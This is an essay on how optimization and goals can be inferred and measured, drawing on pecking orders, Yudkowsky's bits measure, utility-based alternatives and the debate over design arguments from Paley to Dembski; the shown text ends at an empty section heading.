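# Optimized for a Purpose: How Optimization Is Inferred and What Alignment with a Goal Means

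## The question and the terms it needs

To optimize a thing is to push it toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. A locksmith does this deliberately when cutting a key to fit a lock. Natural selection does it without intent, and over many generations it produced eyes that focus light. Someone who saw neither process can often work out from the key or the eye alone that something shaped it, and for what purpose. How far to trust such inferences is an old question. Philosophers study it as part of teleology, the study of purposes, and biologists run into it whenever they say that a trait is "for" something. More recently, it has become a problem in agent foundations, a small field in which researchers try to define goals and agents mathematically.

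John Wentworth, a researcher in that field, took it up in the 2025 essay *What Is The Alignment Problem?* The essay is eventually about artificial intelligence, but Wentworth starts with the simplest thing he can find that might be called "aligned", a pile of driftwood. Somebody walking along a beach notices that the pieces lock together tightly into a sphere, like a three-dimensional jigsaw. Piles of driftwood don't normally do that, so the walker concludes that something shaped the pieces to fit. Wentworth leaves open whether it was a person or some strange natural process.

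The walker could now be claiming that something optimized the wood, that it optimized the wood to fit into a sphere, or that this goal is aligned with, opposed to, or orthogonal to the walker's own goals (orthogonal means neither helping nor hindering). These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. Suppose the tide had carried off half the pieces. The remaining joints might still fit too snugly to be an accident, so the walker could be sure that something had shaped the wood without knowing whether the whole had been a ball or a bowl. Examining the wood also can't show how the goal it was optimized for relates to the walker's goals, because that depends on what the walker wants. The sphere is aligned with the goals of a person who wants a garden ornament and orthogonal to those of a person who wants firewood. It is opposed to the goals of a person who needs timber that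 stacks flat in a shed, who would have done better with an ordinary pile.

### The hen that was to be third

Wentworth starts this small because goals in general make sense only if certain patterns hold in the world, and stating a goal precisely is mostly a matter of spelling out those patterns. He gives the example of a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the flock's pecking order. The flock can be drawn with a dot for each hen and an arrow from each hen to any hen she pecks. If the arrows never run in a circle, the farmer can line the hens up so that each pecks only those below her, and "third" refers to a place in the line. If the whole flock pecks in circles, as when A pecks B, B pecks C, and C pecks A, there is no such line and so no third place. The farmer's goal then doesn't describe anything, so he can't be said to have failed to reach it.

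People have been checking whether hens form a line for over a century. The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described the pecking order in print in the 1910s and 1920s. As Holme (2022) points out in *Universality out of order*, Schjelderup-Ebbe already reported circles in it, so the standard example of a ranking is not a complete ranking. The best figures on how much this matters are in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, where Chase and Lindquist (2016) used a record of every attack in 14 groups of four hens over two days. Of the 56 possible trios in these groups, 15 formed a circle at some point, and about half the groups contained a circle at least once. All but one of the circles gave way to a line, and the exception had formed shortly before observation ended. The median circle lasted 2 minutes and 4 seconds, while the median circle-free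 arrangement of a trio lasted more than 49 minutes. Other species look similar. Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022) reviewed a century of research in *The centennial of the pecking order* and concluded that dominance hierarchies vary a good deal in structure but consistently contain fewer circles than chance would produce.

So the farmer's goal is sound for a small flock at most times of day, which is enough for Wentworth, who asks only that the pattern hold approximately. Flocks of more than about ten have a different problem. Observers often see no pecking at all between some pairs, and a missing arrow can leave a hen without a definite place just as a circle can. In a flock of ten, three hens pecking in a circle abolish third place if they are at the top, but not if they are at the bottom. The farmer therefore needs somewhat less than a perfect line. If he can't have even that, Wentworth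 sees two options. The farmer can make getting the flock into line part of the goal, or he can go back to whatever made him want a third-placed hen and pursue that instead.

### The recipe

Applied to alignment, the lesson raises the question of what pattern a thing must show before anyone can sensibly ask whether it is aligned with something, and Wentworth answers with a recipe.

1. Find a part of the world that is well compressed by the description "optimized for something". Roughly, this means that describing it as optimized gives a shorter account of it than any other description one has thought of.
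2. Ask what it seems to have been optimized for. This is its apparent goal.
3. Compare the apparent goal with some other goal, usually one's own.

Wentworth presents none of these steps as finished. What counts as well compressed depends on background knowledge. A book of random numbers can't be shortened by itself, but someone who owns another copy needs almost no description of it. His open problems include which background knowledge to assume, if the test is to match human judgments of what looks optimized, and how to allow for imperfect optimization. For the sphere on the beach, allowing for imperfection would mean deciding how loose the joints can get before the sphere stops counting as optimized.

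When we try to identify an apparent goal, the same evidence usually fits several goals, a problem called underdetermination. Wentworth thinks this is manageable with some care. He is more worried about what sort of mathematical object a goal is, which he calls a particularly central open problem. He writes little in the essay about comparing two goals, and in a reply to a reader he called the meaning of "aligned" between two goals the biggest piece the essay leaves unaddressed.

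He gives too little weight to another item on his list, the question of which concrete features make something look optimized. The recipe works with things that look optimized, but he doesn't say what those features are, so a walker on a beach wouldn't know what to look for.

### Outcomes and rankings

Suppose the farmer had three hens and has just bought a fourth. Four hens make six pairs, and the arrow in each pair can point either way, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible pecking patterns. Together, these patterns make up the *state space*, the set of all configurations the system could be in.

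The farmer likes some patterns better than others. Suppose he ranks the patterns with the new hen third at the top, every other straight line below them, and all patterns containing a circle at the bottom. A ranking of outcomes from worse to better is called a *preference ordering*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the two conditions that such an ordering must meet. Any two outcomes must be comparable, with ties allowed, and the ranking must be transitive, so that if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person's preferences must meet either condition. Transitivity is the same condition that applied to the hens. If someone strictly prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, none of the three is best, for the same reason that a circle of hens has no top hen.

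A preference ordering ranks outcomes but doesn't show how much one is preferred to another. It can record that the farmer would rather have the new hen third than second, but not how much he would give up for that. A *utility function* adds this information by assigning a number to each outcome and treating the gaps between the numbers as meaningful. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest. To place Bangkok between the other two, we can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok and a lottery that gives either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, or 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

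The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, the three cities score 1, 4 and 5, which describes the same traveller equally well. A utility function is therefore fixed only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. This is a problem when comparing the goals of two parties, because two travellers can have identical utility functions even if one has always longed to visit Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option.

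The extra information makes it possible to weigh risks. A fair coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But these averages are meaningless if the numbers only rank the outcomes, because replacing the 5 with a 10 would leave the ranking unchanged and raise the second toss's average to 5, making it look better instead.

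### Chance and evidence

To judge whether the farmer influenced where his hen ended up, one has to know how often she would have ended up there anyway. The *baseline distribution* gives the probabilities that outcomes would have if nothing had been optimizing. The simplest baseline for the flock comes from tossing a fair coin for each arrow, which gives each of the 64 patterns a probability of 1/64. Chase and Lindquist start their computer simulations from this assumption, and they give the chance that a random flock of n hens forms a straight line as n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2), where n! is the number of ways to line up n hens. For four hens that is 24/64, or 37.5%. The chance falls to about 12% for five hens and a quarter of one percent for seven. Of the 24 straight lines for four hens, six have the new hen in third place. In a flock of four, any circle leaves no hen in third place, so her chance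 of being third is 6/64, a little over 9%.

Real hens, however, avoid circles from the start and soon break up any that form, so a better baseline than coin tosses would largely assume a straight line. If nothing is known about the newcomer's strength, it would also give her an equal chance at each of the four places, which makes her chance of being third about 25%. The two calculations use the same outcome and the same ranking of outcomes by the farmer, and differ only in what they assume would happen without him. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes the general point in *The probabilistic turn* that probabilities always rest on assumptions. The chance that the first card dealt is the ace of spades is 1/52 for an ordinary shuffled pack, but 1 for a pack containing only aces of spades.

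Small probabilities are easier to handle in *bits*. Each bit is a halving, so a probability of 1/2 is one bit, 1/4 is two bits, and 1/8 is three. The number of bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky used bits to measure how small a target a process has hit. His *optimization power* is the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the actual outcome, expressed in bits. The new hen's third place is about 3.4 bits on the coin-toss baseline and 2 bits on the realistic one.

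Improbability under the baseline is only half of what an observer needs. Suppose a neighbour looks over the fence, sees the new hen in third place, and wonders whether the farmer interfered. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the observation would have if the hypothesis were true. If the farmer gets his way nine times in ten when he interferes, the likelihood of "he interfered" is 0.9, and on the realistic baseline the likelihood of "he left them alone" is 0.25. The observation favours interference by a factor of 3.6. It would be a mistake to read the 0.9 as the probability that he interfered. That also depends on how common interference was to begin with, and *Bayes' rule* says how to combine the two:

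Pr(hypothesis given observation) = Pr(observation given hypothesis) × Pr(hypothesis) / Pr(observation)

If the neighbour believes that farmers interfere with one flock in ten, he should expect interference in 100 of every 1,000 flocks. The new hen ends up third in 90 of those 100 flocks, and in 225 of the 900 where the farmer doesn't interfere. The farmer therefore interfered in 90 of the 315 flocks with the new hen third, so the neighbour should put the probability of interference at about 29%. If he used the coin-toss baseline, he would expect only about 84 such flocks among the 900 and would put the probability at 52%. This poor choice of baseline would lead him to conclude that the farmer probably interfered, when he should conclude that the farmer probably didn't.

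Sober contrasts Bayesians, who hold that science should work out how probable its hypotheses are, with frequentists, who refuse to assign probabilities to hypotheses. A frequentist could accept the 0.9 and the 0.25 but would not do the last step of the calculation. That refusal seems unnecessary for the farmers, since someone could count how many of them interfere. It is more reasonable for the driftwood, because nobody has a count of the strange natural processes that carve wood into jigsaws, or a list of all the shapes the sea might have given the pieces. Wentworth's compression test instead compares how many bits it takes to state each explanation together with the facts it has to account for. He offers it as a model of what people do by instinct when they decide that such a pile can't be an accident.

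## Measuring how unlikely an outcome is by chance

The new hen's third place came to 2 bits on the realistic baseline. The same calculation, from *Measuring Optimization Power*, works whenever someone can rank the possible outcomes and assign them probabilities. If p(y) is the baseline probability of outcome y, the optimization power of outcome x is −log₂ Σ p(y), where the sum runs over every y that ranks at least as high as x.

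Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and someone gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so their total probability is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits. The worst scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good. A one-in-a-million result scores log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky takes logarithms because the raw numbers soon become unmanageable. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

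An example in Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) shows that the score in bits isn't simply the number of successes. If someone tosses three fair coins and wants heads, three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1, because half of the possible results have at least two heads.

Actions usually have several possible outcomes. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel define the optimization power of an action as the average score of its outcomes, weighted by how probable the action makes them. Assume again that the flock always forms a line. A farmer who succeeds nine times in ten scores 2 bits for each success and 0 for each failure, for an average of 1.8 bits. Leaving the hens alone also has some optimization power, averaging half a bit, because the new hen comes third a quarter of the time anyway.

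Altair avoids this by measuring change. He calls Yudkowsky's quantity *absolute optimization*, since it belongs to a single state, and defines *relative optimization* as the later state's score minus the earlier state's. Moving from fourth best to second best of the eight outcomes scores 1 bit, moving back scores −1, and staying put scores 0. Some systems improve without help, so in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) he also suggests subtracting the average change over a range of starting states. Working in bits also helps when assessing a system over a long period. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a ranking alone gives no way to add up a system's performance over time, so one can only pick out a single moment, such as the worst or the median. The post mentions Altair's measures as a way around this.

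All of these scores depend on having the right ranking. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if we rank that exact sequence first after seeing it. Yudkowsky replies that we should credit a mind with a goal only if stating the goal shortens the whole description of what happened, a criterion close to Wentworth's compression test.

### Results that did not happen

In statistics, a *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some default hypothesis is true. Optimization power is a p-value written in bits, with the baseline as the default hypothesis. *Everything Wrong With P-Values Under One Roof* repeats the statistician Harold Jeffreys's complaint that p-values can lead people to reject a true hypothesis because it failed to predict results that never occurred.

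A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* made the same complaint about Yudkowsky's claim that his measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating". If we know that any optimizer would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though the baseline chance of doing so well is only 1 in 1,024. Suppose a coin lands heads 66 times in 100 tosses. A fair coin does at least that well about once in 1,100 attempts, so the result scores 10.1 bits. But if the only alternative we suspect is a two-headed coin, which would have scored 100 bits, the 34 tails rule it out.

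The commenter allowed that the inference works if an optimizer is as likely to reach any one number of bits as any other. Even then, the bits overstate the evidence. Suppose an optimizer is equally likely to land anywhere from 0 to 100 bits, and outcomes are fine-grained enough to make every score possible. Its chance of landing between 10 and 11 bits is 1 in 100, while the baseline chance is 1/1,024 − 1/2,048, or 1 in 2,048. An outcome in that range therefore favours an optimizer by a factor of about 20, not the 1,024 that 10 bits would suggest. An outcome between 5 and 6 bits counts slightly against an optimizer.

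Above that point each extra bit doubles the factor, so Yudkowsky is right that high scores are strong evidence on these assumptions. The first six bits or so only offset not knowing how strong the optimizer is. He allows for this when he says that some of the evidence goes into supporting the existence of an optimizer, some into inferring its target and some into inferring its power. The objection therefore rules out treating optimization power as the weight of the evidence, but not using it to score how well things turned out.

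Adding up the probabilities of outcomes at least as good also lets us score outcomes that vary continuously. Each exact outcome then usually has probability zero, so its own probability is useless as a score. For example, if a number is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 and higher is better, 0.75 has probability zero, but the chance of drawing at least 0.75 is 1/4, which gives a score of 2 bits.

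### Choosing the baseline

In 2012, *How to measure optimisation power* asked what "a million random tries" means. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrated the problem with tacos, which are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. If we only count possible states, having a taco scores the same in both places. We can correct this by weighting each state by its probability. Suppose one in four people wandering around Berkeley would end up with a taco without trying, compared with one in a million in the desert. Having a taco then scores 2 bits in Berkeley and 19.9 in the desert.

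Those scores seem reasonable, but they come entirely from the two probabilities we put in. The commenter argued that finding the default distribution is basically the whole problem, because knowing how likely a taco is in each place is close to knowing how hard it is to get one, which is what we wanted to measure.

A reply in the same discussion uses the example of a robot that tidies a room. The natural baseline is how tidy the room would be without the robot. If there is a 1 in 2,048 chance that it would be tidy anyway, a tidy room counts as 11 bits. An experimenter can check that figure by setting up the same mess with and without the robot and comparing the results. This works well for a robot, which can be left out, but it helps much less with the driftwood, because the walker on the beach doesn't know what to remove.

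Even when the mechanism is clear, there can be several reasonable baselines. Altair imagines space probes that land on a foggy planet and roll into the same spot. This is surprising if we assume the ground is flat, but not once we know there is a crater. He also considers a rocket that brings samples back to Earth. We could compare its arrival with every position in the space between the two planets, every outcome that releases the same energy, or every orbit that has that energy and passes through the launch site. The more we assume about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival becomes. Altair concludes that there isn't always a clear, objective way to measure optimization, and that the answer depends on what we want to measure against.

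Some baselines are still plainly wrong. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined ranking the ordinary course of physics first and a "zillion" ways of breaking the laws of physics below it. If we count all of these as equally likely, everything that happens looks highly optimized. In the example with eight outcomes, adding 1,016 impossible bad ones would raise the score for second best from 2 bits to 9. Giving the impossible outcomes a probability of zero returns the score to 2 bits. So the baseline should describe what could really have happened, and scores are comparable only if they use the same baseline.

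Even with a good baseline, optimization power doesn't measure ability or effort. If one button produces the best possible world and the button beside it produces a taco, pressing the first scores far higher, though both are equally easy to press. An early commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* wondered what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people get unlikely things. Another pointed out that climbing a single hill seems easier than finding the highest peak in a mountain range, even if the two summits are equally improbable under random choice. Yudkowsky answered that he had deliberately left the search out of the measure, because a problem that is hard for one kind of search can be easy for another. His reason is fair, but leaving the search out means we can't infer a clever optimizer from a high score.

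### When the outcome is no surprise

Garrett Baker, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objected that the measure seems to make optimization disappear as we learn more. Someone who writes a program knows what outcome it will reach and isn't surprised when it does. It would be odd if writing the program stopped it from being an optimizer.

Altair replied that surprise should be measured as if there were no optimizer. The owner of the tidying robot may be certain that it will tidy the room, but the 1 in 2,048 chance applies to the room without the robot, so the score is still 11 bits. Learning that the room would almost certainly have stayed messy without the robot can even raise the score.

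Baker objected to the measure, comparing it to a definition of atoms that only describes how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair answered that the measure was never meant as a definition. He takes optimization to be a system's state moving up an ordering, and the bits measure how much optimization there is, just as length measures how long an object is without defining what an object is.

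Altair's reply answers the original objection, but complete knowledge is still a problem. Someone who knew exactly what would happen without the robot would give a tidy room a probability of either 0 or 1, so the robot's success would count as either infinitely many bits or none. To get a number in between, we need either some ignorance about the room or a range of starting conditions, such as a hundred different messes. The second option seems better because other people can check how often the rooms end up tidy without the robot, but someone still has to decide which messes to include.

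### How much better

Optimization power uses only a ranking, so the second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Altair doesn't consider this a fault, because he thinks optimization only requires moving up an ordering. In his view, utilities are for agents that have to choose between gambles. Natural selection, for example, involves no such choices.

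That defence is reasonable for single outcomes, but it fails when we average over the possible outcomes of an action. The traveller in the earlier example has utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 3/4 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. If all three are equally likely on the baseline, a certain trip to Bangkok scores 0.58 bits, while a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam averages 0.79 bits. The measure therefore ranks the coin toss above Bangkok, although the coin toss has an expected utility of only 1/2 and the traveller would rather go to Bangkok.

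The obvious remedy is to use the utilities, but the result must not change when we multiply them all by a positive number or add a constant to each. A simple gain in expected utility doubles if we double all the utilities. Dividing the gain by the baseline's expected utility fixes this, but the result still changes if we add a constant. A trip to Cardiff scores 0.71 with the utilities above and 0.5 with the equivalent utilities 1, 4 and 5. Wentworth recasts utility maximization as shortening descriptions, which also gives an answer in bits, but MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that doubling the utilities doubles the differences between actions.

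They tried measuring every utility relative to the worst outcome's. Their score is minus the logarithm of the share of the baseline's expected utility, measured this way, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. Shifting or rescaling the utilities no longer changes the score, but it now depends on which outcome we include as the worst. They write that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the score arbitrarily low.

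Adding such an outcome does change the score under their formula, but it raises the score instead of lowering it. Suppose we add falling into a volcano, with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening. Cardiff's score rises from 0.81 bits to 1.58, the same as under Yudkowsky's measure, because the three cities are almost equally good when measured from the volcano. The collapse they describe happens with a simpler formula, the logarithm of the ratio of the achieved utility to the baseline's expected utility, both measured from the worst outcome. With that formula, adding the volcano lowers Cardiff's score from 0.78 bits to less than a thousandth of a bit. Neither formula is adequate, because an outcome that can't happen shouldn't affect the score.

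A commenter suggested no longer measuring in bits. We could instead count how many standard deviations the expected utility lies above the baseline average, or use a scale that runs from 0 at that average to 1 at the best outcome. Shifting or rescaling the utilities changes neither measure, and Bangkok scores higher than the coin toss on both. The volcano doesn't affect them as long as its probability is zero.

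### What a measure based on utility can be

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, a sequel to their first post, worked out what a measure must look like if it meets six conditions:

- It changes continuously with the probabilities and utilities.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves it unchanged.
- Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
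- It is zero when an action leaves expected utility where the baseline had it.
- It is higher for actions with higher expected utility.
- The score of a mixture of two actions is the weighted average of their scores.

They prove that a measure meets all six conditions exactly when it is the expected value of the original utility function, rescaled so that zero is the baseline average and some continuous rule sets the unit. Measuring utility in standard deviations is one example, provided the utilities aren't all equal.

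The "impossibility" in the post's full title depends on a seventh, informal condition, that the measure be interesting and not just repeat expected utility. The theorem itself doesn't rule out a measure that meets the other six conditions. The two authors take the theorem as moderately strong evidence that no measure meets all seven, but they concede that utility functions might already be the right way to measure optimization. As a reading of the theorem, that seems right to me for comparing actions by one person's goals, and the search for a measure more like Shannon's information looks less urgent.

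The fifth condition is also open to question. One reader asked why, if the goal is to maximize income, getting away with an armed robbery should count as less optimization than taking a menial job that pays more. The robbery is harder to pull off, but the job scores higher under the fifth condition. One reply was that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit. The two sides seem to disagree about whether the measure should score difficulty or results.

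Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the post also describes, drops the condition on mixtures. It scores an action by the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would give an expected utility at least as high as the action's. The size of the change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. If a smaller change than the action's own would do equally well, the action is scored only on the smaller change. For one trip to Bangkok, the smallest sufficient change lowers Amsterdam's probability from a third to a sixth and raises Cardiff's to a half, a divergence of 0.14 bits. A similar calculation gives a negative score when an action makes things worse. The post includes a proof that the proposal meets the other five conditions.

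The traveller's two tickets show how much the choice matters.

| Measure | Bangkok for certain | Coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam | Unchanged by shifting and rescaling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected optimization power | 0.58 bits | 0.79 bits | Yes |
| Gain divided by baseline expected utility | 0.29 | −0.14 | No |
| Share of utility above the worst outcome | 0 bits | 0.40 bits | Yes |
| Standard deviations above baseline | 0.39 | −0.20 | Yes |
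| Garrabrant's proposal | 0.14 bits | −0.02 bits | Yes |

In 2008, Yudkowsky had suggested another way to handle actions. If we know the utilities, we can rank whole plans by their expected utility and calculate how unlikely it is that a randomly chosen plan would do at least as well. With four equally likely plans, one for each city and one for the coin toss, Bangkok comes second and scores 1 bit, while the coin toss comes third and scores 0.42 bits. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change the order of the plans, so it doesn't change the scores. However, this method needs a baseline for plans, which may be even harder to justify than one for outcomes.

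Later work has the same scale problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimizing power as a parameter that shifts a baseline distribution towards more valuable outcomes. In its example with four outcomes, setting the parameter to 0 leaves the baseline unchanged, 1 makes the best two outcomes more likely, and 10 makes only the best one more likely. But doubling every value has the same effect as doubling the parameter, so the parameter means little until someone fixes the scale of value.

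*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids this by comparing a system's behaviour with a family of policies, each as random as possible for a given level of expected utility. The score depends on how well the best-fitting policy predicts what the system does, and shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't affect it. The paper also proves that a system can't count as goal-directed towards something it can't affect. Optimization power doesn't rule this out, so a neighbour who only hoped that the new hen would come third could get the same 2-bit score as the farmer.

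## Chance, physical law, selection and design as rival explanations

A high score in bits can come from an ordinary process that the baseline leaves out, so it doesn't show that anything was optimizing. On Chesil Beach in southern England, the pebbles are pea-sized at the western end and closer to fist-sized at the eastern end, 18 miles away. If the pebbles lay in random order, ten picked up from west to east would be in order of increasing size once in 10!, or 3,628,800, attempts. Finding them in that order therefore scores 21.8 bits, but waves and currents sorted the pebbles by carrying stones of different sizes different distances.

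A walker who finds something too orderly for chance therefore has to consider physical law, selection and design. Selection and design would both make the thing optimized, since Wentworth leaves open whether a person or a natural process shaped his driftwood. Physical law alone usually wouldn't. People argued about how to choose between these explanations, mostly for living things, long before anyone measured optimization in bits.

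### Paley's watch

William Paley, an English clergyman, made the best-known argument for design in *Natural Theology* (1802), which went through ten editions in four years, according to Gregory (2009). Paley imagines crossing a heath and finding a stone, which might have lain there forever, and then a watch, which plainly had not.

1. The parts of a watch are shaped and fitted together so that they tell the time, and they wouldn't do so if they were shaped or arranged differently.
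2. The best explanation is that somebody made the watch for that purpose.
3. So the watch had a maker.
4. Living things show the same marks of contrivance.
5. So living things had a maker too.

In the fourth step, Paley claims that nature's contrivances surpass human ones "in a degree which exceeds all computation". Anticipating doubts, he also says he thinks we would be right to infer that a watch had a maker even if we had never seen one made, it sometimes went wrong, or it had parts whose use we couldn't discover.

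The course notes *The design argument* point out that the second step is an inference to the best explanation, so a person could accept the first premise and reject the conclusion without contradiction. The strength of the inference depends on what other explanations are available. There is no serious alternative to design for a watch found on a heath, and Paley could think of few alternatives besides chance for an eye.

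### Hume's objections

David Hume had attacked arguments of this kind in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, after his death. Philo, the sceptic in the dialogues, says that we infer a builder from a house because we have seen houses built, but nobody has seen a world being made. He adds that the world resembles an animal or a vegetable at least as much as a machine, and those come from eggs and seeds.

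Philo then asks what the argument would establish if it worked. A fine ship may be the work of a dull carpenter who copied an art that others had improved over centuries of mistakes. For all we can tell, the world had many makers, or was the first attempt of an infant god who later abandoned it. Finally, he offers alternatives to design. Weber (2011), in *Design and its discontents*, identifies two: random processes across many universes and matter that organizes itself.

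The objection about resemblance is weaker than it seems, because if Paley is only asking which explanation makes the observations more probable, an eye doesn't have to resemble a watch. An alternative explanation would weaken his argument more, but Hume's alternatives were too vague to explain why an eye in particular focuses light. In a passage quoted in *Hume and the Argument for Biological Design*, Elliott Sober says he isn't surprised that intelligent people strongly favoured design when the only alternative was random physical processes.

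### Fit without foresight

Charles Darwin supplied a better alternative in 1859. If the members of a population vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others, those variants become more common. This process requires no foresight. For example, an animal whose light-sensitive patch lies in a shallow pit can tell roughly which direction a shadow is coming from. This helps the animal immediately, and its descendants inherit the pit, which may deepen over generations.

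Keeping partial successes can make an improbable result much easier to reach. Twenty tossed coins all land heads about once in a million attempts, an improbability of 20 bits. But if we keep the heads and toss only the tails again, all 20 coins show heads after an average of 5.7 rounds. The example overstates the power of selection, because every head counts as progress from the start, whereas a population tends to keep a new variant only if it already helps. Even so, it shows why the chance of assembling an eye all at once is almost no guide to the chance that one would evolve.

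Sober compares three hypotheses about why living things are intricate and well suited to surviving. He argues that these features are more probable if living things were designed than if random physical processes made them, and more probable still if they came from random variation and natural selection. The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski objects in *Another Way to Detect Design?*, a three-part essay for the website Metanexus, that Sober gives no numbers for these probabilities and is only reporting how plausible each hypothesis seems to him. That is a fair description of the comparison as Sober states it, and of Paley's original argument.

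### Dembski's filter

Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are best explained by a designer. In *The Design Inference* (1998), he tried to set strict rules for inferring design. Fitelson, Stephens and Sober summarize them in *How Not to Detect Design* (1999). A highly probable event is attributed to regularity, meaning physical law. Any other event is attributed to chance, unless it would be sufficiently improbable by chance and also matches an independently given pattern, which Dembski calls a *specification*. An event that meets both conditions is attributed to design.

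Dembski's favourite example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey who had to decide which party's candidates came first on the ballot, a position that wins votes. He said he drew lots, but the Democrats came first 40 times out of 41. Any exact sequence of 41 fair draws, including one that nobody would find suspicious, has a chance of about 1 in 2 trillion. The relevant pattern, "at least 40 Democrats", covers 42 sequences and has a chance of about 1 in 50 billion, or 35.6 bits. The state's Supreme Court suggested changes to the drawings without concluding that Caputo had cheated. Dembski points this out to correct Fitelson and colleagues, who write that the judges found against him.

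### Drawing the target after the throw

Dembski requires an independent pattern because we can find some pattern in anything if we look for it afterwards. Suppose a dart sticks in a wall two metres square, inside a chalked square one centimetre across. A blind throw, equally likely to land anywhere on the wall, had a 1 in 40,000 chance of landing there. If the thrower drew the square beforehand, the hit is good evidence of aim, because a player who can hit such a square half the time is 20,000 times as likely to hit it as a blind thrower.

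Now suppose the thrower drew the square around the dart after it landed. The dart would be inside the square whether or not the thrower had been aiming. Both likelihoods are 1, so the hit favours neither explanation, however small the square is.

A pattern noticed only after the event can still be evidence against chance. In the first part of the Metanexus essay, Dembski gives the example of codebreakers, who find a cipher's key only after intercepting the message. Once the key turns the message into sensible sentences, nobody doubts that it was a message. The strength of such evidence depends on how many patterns would have impressed us. If the wall had 20 equally striking spots, such as its centre, its corners and a light switch, a blind throw would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting one. If people had been throwing darts at the wall all year, such a hit would be unremarkable.

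Dembski takes into account both the number of attempts and the number of possible targets. In *Design by Elimination vs. Design by Comparison* (2005), he also limits targets to patterns with short descriptions, so that we can't describe whatever happened and call that the target. He estimates that the universe could contain at most 10¹⁵⁰ specified events, multiplying 10⁸⁰ particles by 10²⁵ seconds and 10⁴⁵ changes per particle per second. He therefore rejects chance for any specified event with a probability below 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵⁰, which corresponds to about 499 bits. Fitelson and colleagues reply that the number of events anyone can specify puts no limit on how improbable a real event can be.

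### Why evidence needs a rival

Their main objection is that Dembski never asks how probable the observation would be if there had been a designer. Suppose Jones wins a lottery with 10,000 tickets. Under Dembski's rules, if it is the only lottery ever held, we may have to reject the idea that it was fair simply because Jones won. If there have been many lotteries, we have to stick with chance even if we have good reason to suspect that Jones's cousin rigged the draw. Both results are wrong, because whether we should suspect Jones depends on how good the alternative explanation is.

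An observation can support a hypothesis even if it is improbable under that hypothesis. Suppose that either 10% or 1% of the balls in an urn are green, and seven out of ten drawn are green. This result is very improbable in either case, but if those are the only possibilities, it favours 10% over 1% by a factor of about 7.5 million. Dembski's filter can also wrongly reject physical law as an explanation. A comet's return is a rare event, so the filter's first question would rule out regularity, although Newtonian mechanics predicts the return.

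Dembski answers that we often reject a chance hypothesis without having another to replace it. If a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, we stop believing the tosses were fair before we have thought of an alternative. He also imagines two urns, one with 50% white balls and the other with 70%. Somebody draws a thousand balls, replacing each one, and all of them are white. The probability of this result is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰ for the first urn and 1 in 10¹⁵⁵ for the second. Comparing likelihoods favours the second urn enormously, but Dembski says the only sensible conclusion is that nobody drew at random from either urn.

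That conclusion is itself a rival hypothesis. If somebody was picking out white balls on purpose, a thousand white balls in a row would be practically certain. Even with a prior probability of only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, deliberate picking would still be a far more probable explanation than random draws from either urn. Dembski is right that a tiny probability often prompts us to look for other explanations. But if we knew for certain that the draws were random and that there were only two urns, we would have to accept that the balls came from the second urn by astonishing luck.

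His most damning objection, he says, is that comparing likelihoods in the Caputo case requires first choosing the pattern "at least 40 Democrats", so the comparison relies on the specifications it was supposed to replace. But the comparison doesn't need that pattern. If a cheating Caputo would put the Democrats first 95% of the time, the exact sequence of 41 results favours cheating over fair draws by a factor of about 14 billion. Using "at least 40 Democrats" instead gives about 20 billion. Someone could still rig the comparison by inventing the hypothesis that Caputo intended exactly this sequence, which repeats the chalk square problem. Comparing likelihoods doesn't prevent this, so someone has to judge how plausible the hypothesis was before seeing the results.

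### What a designer would do

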